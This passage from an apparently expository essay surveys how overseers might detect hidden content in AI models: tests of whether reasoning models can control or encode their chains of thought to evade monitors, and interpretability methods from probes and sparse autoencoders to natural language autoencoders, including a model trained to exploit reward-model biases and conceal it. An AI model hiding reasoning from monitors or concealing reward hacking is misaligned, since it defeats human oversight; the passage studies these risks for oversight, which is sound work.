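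A student acquires the trait through changes to its weights, so subliminal learning doesn't show that a model can find a hidden message in its own reasoning as it works. But developers who train one model on another's reasoning can't rule out an unwanted trait by reading the text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that a trait that reaches the first student in a chain fades only slowly as each student teaches the next. Researchers do have other ways to find such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from the changes to a student's weights, and cites earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

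### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

To hide a message deliberately, a model would have to control how it words its reasoning while still solving the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tests the simpler ability to follow an instruction about how the reasoning is written, such as to use only lowercase or to avoid a certain word. Its evaluation, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing such an instruction with a benchmark problem. A model's score is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

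OpenAI tested 13 models and reported a range of 0.1 to 15.4 per cent for the current frontier models among them. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 among the 13.

Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that models readily follow such instructions in their final answers, and it describes the reason for the difference as an open question. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and longer reasoning reduced that control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. In one OLMo model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten, although OpenAI found in November 2026 that reinforcement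 learning can increase this kind of control.

Scores on CoT-Control have since risen. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on as few as 240 examples of following instructions in their reasoning, and their average score rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent, although the CoT-Control tasks differed from the training examples. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which show a much larger rise in the newest models, from 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

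A high score doesn't show that a model can hide a second meaning in fluent text, which is much harder than avoiding a word. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor, according to Inc. Russia. A low score is evidence against deliberate concealment, but a model might still arrive at a code through rewards alone, without planning one, as Lewis's clerks could.

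OpenAI reports that it has seen no evidence of Astra concealing reasoning within ordinary text. Successful concealment would also leave little for a reader to see, so a comparison with a Sentinel would be more informative. This comparison would be hard to arrange for a model as capable as Astra, because a weaker Sentinel might miss things that Astra hadn't hidden, and an equally able one from the same developer might share Astra's way of encoding information. Anwar and colleagues saw a hint of such sharing when they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Other GPT-4.1 models recovered more from its text than the newer GPT-5 models did, possibly because they had similar habits.

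## Whether an activation has one correct reading

An overseer who suspects that a model's text leaves something out can look for it in the activations, but every method of reading them relies on assumptions about how networks store information. Two researchers can apply different methods to the same activation, or the same method twice, and get different readings. At least one of them may have made a mistake, or there may be nothing about the network that makes one reading more correct than the other.

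### What a successful result shows

To build a linear probe for wrong totals, a researcher runs a model on several thousand expense claims and records the activation h at one layer and token position. An optimiser then adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until w · h + b is positive for claims with wrong totals and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new claims, the activation contains information about wrong totals that a weighted sum can extract, though the network might never use that information.

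Probes can also pick up accidental patterns. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a property grows as models get larger. A more flexible probe might memorise the answers, and researchers never agreed on how flexible a probe should be.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list f, in which most of the numbers are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction, or feature, for each number that isn't zero:

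f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here the W's and b's are learned weights and constants, and σ is a function that keeps f sparse and free of negative numbers. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the main part of the training objective as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and S(f) penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. A popular variant called TopK drops S(f) and keeps only the k largest numbers in f.

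The researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "wrong total". A good reconstruction shows that a few learned directions are enough to rebuild most of the activation, but the network may not compute with those directions, and the labels may be wrong.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses an activation. A researcher saves an activation from a claim with a wrong total, then substitutes it while the model processes a claim with a correct total. If the model now returns the second claim instead of approving it, something in the activation affects the decision. To find out what, the researcher needs pairs of claims that differ only in the total, or has to replace only part of the activation. Even then, the substitution might activate pathways that are normally dormant, a problem Makelov and colleagues raised.

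Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm. Suppose the algorithm checks whether the total is wrong, stores the result as v, and returns the claim if v is true or a receipt is missing. Claim A has no faults and claim B has a wrong total. If we run the algorithm on claim A but give v its value from claim B, the algorithm returns claim A.

The researcher makes the same swap in the network. An alignment map φ first rewrites the activation in new coordinates, where one block represents v. The researcher replaces that block with the block from claim B, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Researchers often take a high score as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, but whether it is depends on which alignment maps they allow.

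### The same behaviour in different coordinates

Suppose an activation has two numbers. It is (1, 0) for a claim with a wrong total, (0, 1) for one with a missing receipt, and (1, 1) for one with both faults. The next layer has weights W = (2, 1), so its scores in favour of returning these claims are 2, 1 and 3 respectively.

We can rotate every activation by multiplying it by the matrix R, whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). We then rotate the next weights to match by replacing W with WRᵀ = (0.4, 2.2), where Rᵀ is the opposite rotation.

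| Claim | Original activation | Score | Rotated activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 |
| Missing receipt | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 3 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 3 |

The scores stay the same because (WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh. But the first number, which used to mean "wrong total", is now positive for a wrong total, negative for a missing receipt and slightly negative for both. So we can't infer from the network's behaviour what each number in its activations stands for.

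The rotation preserves the direction for a wrong total but changes its coordinates from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ gives 1, 0 and 1 for the three rotated activations, the same values the first number had before the rotation. A linear probe could find this direction in either network. The rotation is therefore a problem for interpreting single coordinates, but not for interpreting directions.

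Real networks aren't purely linear, and many contain functions that act on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU doesn't change the original activations, but it changes the rotated activation for a missing receipt to (0, 0.6), which raises the score from 1 to 1.32. The rotated network no longer behaves like the original, so the choice of coordinates at that point isn't arbitrary. An engineer can still make some changes without affecting the network's behavior, such as swapping two neurons along with their weights, or doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights applied to it.

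Normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size before the next layer uses it, rules out fewer transformations than a ReLU does. Simple rescaling still allows rotations, because they don't change an activation's length, but it rules out most transformations that stretch the activation. Some models also subtract the average of the coordinates first, which allows only rotations that preserve the line along which all coordinates are equal. Many rotations therefore remain possible in the residual stream, which has no ReLU of its own.

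Sparsity can favour some directions over others, but which ones it favours depends on the data as well as the network. If few claims have both faults, the original coordinates describe nearly every faulty claim with a single non-zero number. A common sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values, which gives 1 for a wrong total in the original coordinates and about 1.41 in the rotated ones. If the two faults usually came together, the same penalty would favour a single feature for both, because the penalty for (1, 1) is 2 with two separate features and about 1.41 with one feature of standard length pointing that way. A researcher who collected different claims could therefore find different features in the same network.

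### Harding's criteria and a supposed truth probe

After choosing a direction, a researcher still has to interpret it. In Harding's tests for probes, an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the activation can misrepresent the property.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence on all three from a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that the feature was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. The feature was most active only for that bridge, which counts against readings such as "bridge" or "famous landmark". When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model's output described the model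 as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but such an extreme value is weak evidence about its normal use. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the feature can misrepresent, because training can give it the function of representing the bridge.

A probe for truth is harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher trains one on simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain", and labels its direction "true". Nearly all the true statements are also widely believed, so the direction might track popular belief rather than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann have raised similar problems for truth probes.

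The direction carries information about both properties, so both readings meet the first criterion. They also meet the second if all we know is that pushing the activation along this direction turns the model's "no" into "yes", since both predict that. The third criterion only requires that error be possible. If the direction means "true", it is in error when it is active for the popular but false claim that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye. That isn't an error if the direction means "widely believed", but being active for a claim that hardly anyone believes would be. Since both readings meet all three criteria, the researcher needs evidence that fits one and not the other.

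An overseer has good reason to want that evidence, because a lie detector based on popular belief would miss a lie when the model deliberately repeated a common misconception, and would flag the model for stating a truth that most people don't believe.

Researchers can test whether the direction means "true" or "widely believed" by using statements that are popular but false, or true but obscure. If the direction follows the truth for both kinds, it doesn't track popular belief. If it follows popularity, the result is ambiguous, because the direction could still mean "true" if the model itself believes the misconceptions. The researchers could then ask the model whether each misconception is true and whether most people believe it, and alter the activation along the direction for each question. If the direction means "true", this should mainly affect the first answer. Under a theory like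 Shea's, "widely believed" might still be the better reading if the model has only learned to predict what people write.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can list every candidate explanation of a network if it is small enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tried two common strategies for explaining how it worked.

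The first strategy starts with a circuit, here meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse", which need different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

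No network had exactly one circuit explanation. When the researchers enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700.

Some of this variety comes from the rule that every neuron must stand for a logic gate. Imagine a neuron that counts the ones in two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible input pairs. If a researcher treats values above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if the threshold is 1.5, it computes AND. Each gate only partly describes the count. The rest of the circuit will rule out some choices, but several can survive if other neurons carry overlapping information.

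A task with only four basic inputs also gives little evidence for telling the explanations apart. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. More demanding tasks may narrow the choice, but they can still leave more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

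Researchers have begun to look for the same problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests whether different circuits are only different samples of the same computation, and finds that its own alternative circuits aren't functionally interchangeable. In that case, it matters which one a researcher reports. But the alternatives also make different predictions, so further tests could rule some of them out.

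### When the alignment map does the work

Causal abstraction seems to set a higher standard, because the network has to respond to interventions as the algorithm does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard means nothing if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

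1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on every input leaving a distinct activation. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input from the activation and compute what the algorithm would have stored at that point. After a swap, it can pick an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map gets a perfect score because it carries out the algorithm's computation itself.

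Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia language models, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". Their algorithm stored which of the two names began the second sentence, then chose the other. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem didn't apply to them, and the map must have supplied the missing ability.

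Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation, gave more believable results. They came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in directions or flat subspaces. Sutter and colleagues found this inference intuitively appealing but couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Some studies have also found that networks store some information in non-linear form, which a linear map could miss.

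The flexible maps failed a different check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low. The maps could handle new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on those wouldn't have revealed the problem. A map that has found a real variable in the network should still work when the names change.

This theorem resembles Putnam's argument about permuted reference. But Putnam's rival interpretations agree on the truth value of every sentence, while a good alignment map and a bad one can give different results on new names. The theorem is therefore evidence that causal abstraction needs more constraints, but only weak evidence that activations lack determinate content.

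*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that if researchers can choose any level of detail for their descriptions, whether two models work in the same way depends only on whether they give the same outputs. It therefore fixes the level of detail in advance and limits which alignments are allowed. One circuit can still have several interpretations, each at a different level of detail, and the paper accepts this limitation as necessary for meaningful comparison.

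### Features that depend on size and chance

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would produce a complete list of the features in a model. Leask and colleagues said such a list would have to be unique, include every feature, and contain no feature that breaks down into simpler ones. They tested the last two requirements on autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

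Researchers tested whether a smaller autoencoder was complete by adding features from a larger one. A feature that improved the reconstruction held information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that made it worse repeated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

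To test whether features break down further, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These breakdowns were only approximate, accounting for 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions. A language model that read the labels of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

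The sparsity penalty helps explain these combinations. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one could learn all nine combinations and use only one for each object, such as "blue square". The penalty favours the combined features because fewer are active at once, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

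Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of them on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other autoencoder. Autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them, while those with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of features appeared in just one, and some of these had labels that predicted their activity well.

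Some autoencoders are more stable than this. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training and in autoencoders with the older penalty on the sum of f. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

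The stable features mattered much more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing four unstable features did less damage than removing one stable feature. Unstable features also responded more often to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments, and stable ones to phrases or broader meanings.

The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the autoencoders recovered part of the plane's structure. In such a case,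 a researcher can identify the region but not the separate features within it, much as in the rotation example.

This is evidence that autoencoders can recover individual features under favourable conditions. It doesn't prove that real networks meet those conditions, or that crowding explains every unstable feature. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the features remained unstable. The older penalty nearly eliminated unstable features but gave a less accurate reconstruction.

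Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but an automatic labelling system could still describe many of the features well. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Stability is better evidence, but it isn't proof. If the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate features for colour and shape, all 96 autoencoders could learn the combined feature even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

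### Rival readings and compatible ones

Some of these readings differ but are compatible. Williams and colleagues, who question whether a network has a single true decomposition, don't think feature splitting has to be a problem. Biologists can study the same animal as a system of organs, cells or molecules without having to choose one as the real animal. Similarly, "Einstein" and a combination of "scientist", "famous" and "German" could both correctly describe the same activation. Its content may be determinate even though there are several ways to express it.

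Other readings, such as "true" and "widely believed", do conflict, but they predict different results in experiments that researchers could run. Until someone runs them, the evidence can't show which reading is correct, though the activation may still have one correct reading.

The XOR network comes closer to real indeterminacy, since it has only four basic inputs and many explanations fit all of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any component out. They doubt that simplicity alone could single out one explanation, because it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for having one node more than another. If several explanations pass every test, this might resemble classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

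An incomplete list of features is a more practical problem. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list every feature in a model, which might let them check that the model will never lie. Even if an overseer finds no feature for deception in one sparse autoencoder, the model may still have a direction for deception, which another autoencoder with different starting weights might find.

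## Turning activations into words

With a probe or a sparse autoencoder, a researcher has to decide what to call each direction. Other methods generate the words, from short lists of vocabulary items to whole paragraphs, which makes them much easier to use. But there is no reference that gives the correct meaning of each activation, so their output can't be checked against one. An overseer therefore needs to know what each method rewards, because that determines in what ways its output has to be accurate.

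### Reading through the model's own vocabulary

A model ends each forward pass by rescaling its final vector and multiplying it by a fixed matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "receipt" ranks first halfway through the network, the activation already points towards that word, provided that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Late layers roughly share those coordinates, but early layers don't, and the lens often produces nonsense there. The logit lens has no training objective, so it isn't trained to produce a plausible story.

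The tuned lens adds a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output probabilities, which rewards predicting what the model will say next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that when the model has to work through an unwritten intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

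Their own method, the Jacobian lens, corrects the coordinates without training. They calculate how a small change to an activation at position t would change the final layer at t and every later position t′, then average the results over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

If J left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. The readout's meaning is therefore definite but modest, since "receipt" at the top of the list indicates only a disposition to write "receipt", whatever the model uses that word for. If reinforcement learning had given the word a new use, an overseer who read the list as ordinary English would misunderstand it, just as they would misunderstand the reasoning text. The readout also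 misses concepts that no single token expresses.

### What happens when researchers swap the words

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to each token, so researchers can swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was not in the prompt or the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

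Swapping the intermediate concepts worked about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used the concept before it computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8".

Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. To test whether the J-space part of an activation has a special role, they measured each concept's vector without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance in one experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the other. They then swapped each part separately.

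| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five when asked to name one | New answer came first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder had most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that the words from the lens are more than correlates, at least on tasks like these.

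Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total variance in the activations. Variance measures the size of a signal, not how much the model uses it, but other experiments also found a lot of processing outside the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and, when naming an author who wrote in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model is doing.

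The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were essentially unaffected. Anthropic summarises this as the loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which is a little too broad, because the model did much better at school mathematics when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. So when a word doesn't appear in the lens, an overseer has only weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information.

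### Asking a model about an activation

A list such as "director", "receipt", "approve" doesn't show how the words are related. The model might be approving the claim because of the director's rank or despite it. A language model could write a sentence that makes the difference clear.

Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, takes a prompt that asks for an interpretation and replaces an ordinary token's vector with the activation being studied. The model then continues the text. The method adds no training, so the only training objective behind the answer is the model's original one of continuing text.

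LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains a model for the task. Researchers collect activations from transcripts in which some property is already known, for example because an instruction told the model to discuss quantum mechanics. They then fine-tune a second model to answer questions about the property, given only the activation. In its simplest form, the objective is to minimise

−log p(correct answer | question, activation)

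Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They improved the oracles by training them on more tasks, including recovering the text around an activation.

This objective rewards a correct answer whether or not the oracle used the activation to reach it. If nearly all the directors' claims in the training set were approved, an oracle could learn to answer "yes" whenever a question mentioned a director. To detect this, a researcher can ask the same question with the activation removed or replaced with one from a different claim. If the oracle is right 80 per cent of the time with the correct activation and 75 per cent with the wrong one, most of its success comes from the question and general knowledge.

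Oracles' answers seem to depend partly on cues in the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could move their scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unfounded explanation about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so oracles trained on more varied questions may be more reliable.

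### Rebuilding an activation from a description

Someone also has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders partly to avoid this. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only z and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

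This is another signalling game, with the verbaliser as sender, the reconstructor as receiver and the overseer as auditor. Any code would work if the reconstructor could read it. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first fine-tuning both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on English text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this text by reading snippets and guessing what a language model would have to be thinking about at the end of each one. The researchers then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the resulting style. The verbaliser writes English because of the fine-tuning and the penalty, and the reconstruction objective does not favour English. Sheffield and colleagues exclude strongly optimised autoencoder text from their natural-language-rooted steps for this reason.

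The objective also ignores some perfectly good information, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. If h and ĥ both have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to z. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The description "north or east" rules out two directions and reduces the lowest possible error from 2 to about 0.59. "East or west" rules out two directions as well, but they cancel out, so μ(z) is zero and the error stays at 2. The verbaliser gets no credit for this description, although it is just as informative.

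Lek and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The description "east or west" then helps whenever the copy leaves north and east equally plausible, because it rules out north. In three models, this objective kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, whether or not the description is true.

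### Whether the descriptions are a code

If the verbaliser's choice of words carried hidden information, rewriting the description should make it harder to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change caused only a small drop in the variance explained, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused larger drops, but those changes also remove ordinary content.

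Translation into French would probably destroy a code that depended on particular English words. It would preserve false statements, though, and these can also carry information. In one case, the verbaliser wrongly described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a particular source. That description still gives a reconstructor evidence that the topic is Korean history. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting true ones increased the reconstruction error most, and deleting related false ones increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These trends were noisy, but they fit an objective that gives credit for being close.

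Lek and colleagues tested whether the descriptions depend on the particular activation or only on its general topic. They used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model that couldn't see either text had to say who lent the book, using the description that belonged to the text or the one that belonged to its twin. The score is

ln[p(correct answer | own description) / p(correct answer | twin's description)]

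A description that mentioned only the loan of a book would score zero. The average score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 before reconstruction training to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. This means the correct answer went from being about 2 to 3 times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one to being about 3 to 11 times as probable. A verbaliser that relied only on general knowledge couldn't have achieved this, because only the activation indicated which twin it was describing.

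The same descriptions contain many false or unsupported details. Lek and colleagues examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The table shows how often a judge could use a description to pick the text's real continuation from ten options, and what share of the description's claims the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
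|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

For a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the Qwen verbaliser produced the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". It had evidently detected that the text revealed someone's real name. Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, because they can describe what the model predicts will come next, but that doesn't account for the invented names.

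When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose along with the quality of the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in theirs stayed roughly constant. Better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more truthful in either case. Lek and colleagues also cite work in which autoencoders that started from different kinds of guesses reconstructed activations about equally well, although their descriptions weren't equally plausible. So different descriptions of the same activations can score about equally well on the training objective.

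Longer training can remove information an overseer wants from the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested autoencoders for the small model Qwen3-8B on nine kinds of task, including identifying the period when a book was written and naming a method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem without writing anything down. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but the scores on these two tasks then declined while the reconstruction kept improving.

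### Planted facts

Researchers can check the accuracy of a translation by using a model whose hidden aim they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have such an aim. It had read invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. AI agents that investigated the model with an autoencoder that translates activations into words could identify the underlying cause without seeing any of its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents, because they revealed individual biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

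Some descriptions even named the Oxford study. That information may have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than the activation, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation and so had been trained on the same documents. A good control would be to give it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned the study. There is already some evidence that the activation mattered. Autoencoders for a later layer named specific biases but didn't mention reward models, although knowledge in the weights should be available whichever layer the activation comes from.

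Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language, using 32 phrasings of the question. With almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read the autoencoder's descriptions than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently revealed information the model couldn't readily report. But the verbaliser is a full language model and may have inferred a book's period from other information in the activation, so an overseer can't be sure whether the original model or the verbaliser made the inference.

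### What would make a translation correct

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains it. Suppose a description reads "a director's claim with a missing receipt, which the model is approving because of the director's rank". The first half may be enough to identify the activation. The second half gives a reason. If that reason adds nothing to the reconstruction, the verbaliser could replace it with a false one and score just as well. If it moves ĥ closer to h, it improves the score whether or not it is true.

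The reason given in a description would count as correct if it matches the role the activation plays in producing the output. Researchers can test this without a dictionary by changing the activation and checking whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Unlike reconstruction, this test is independent of the verbaliser's training, which never rewarded it for the model's later behaviour.

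Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such tests by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, and the description indicated that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

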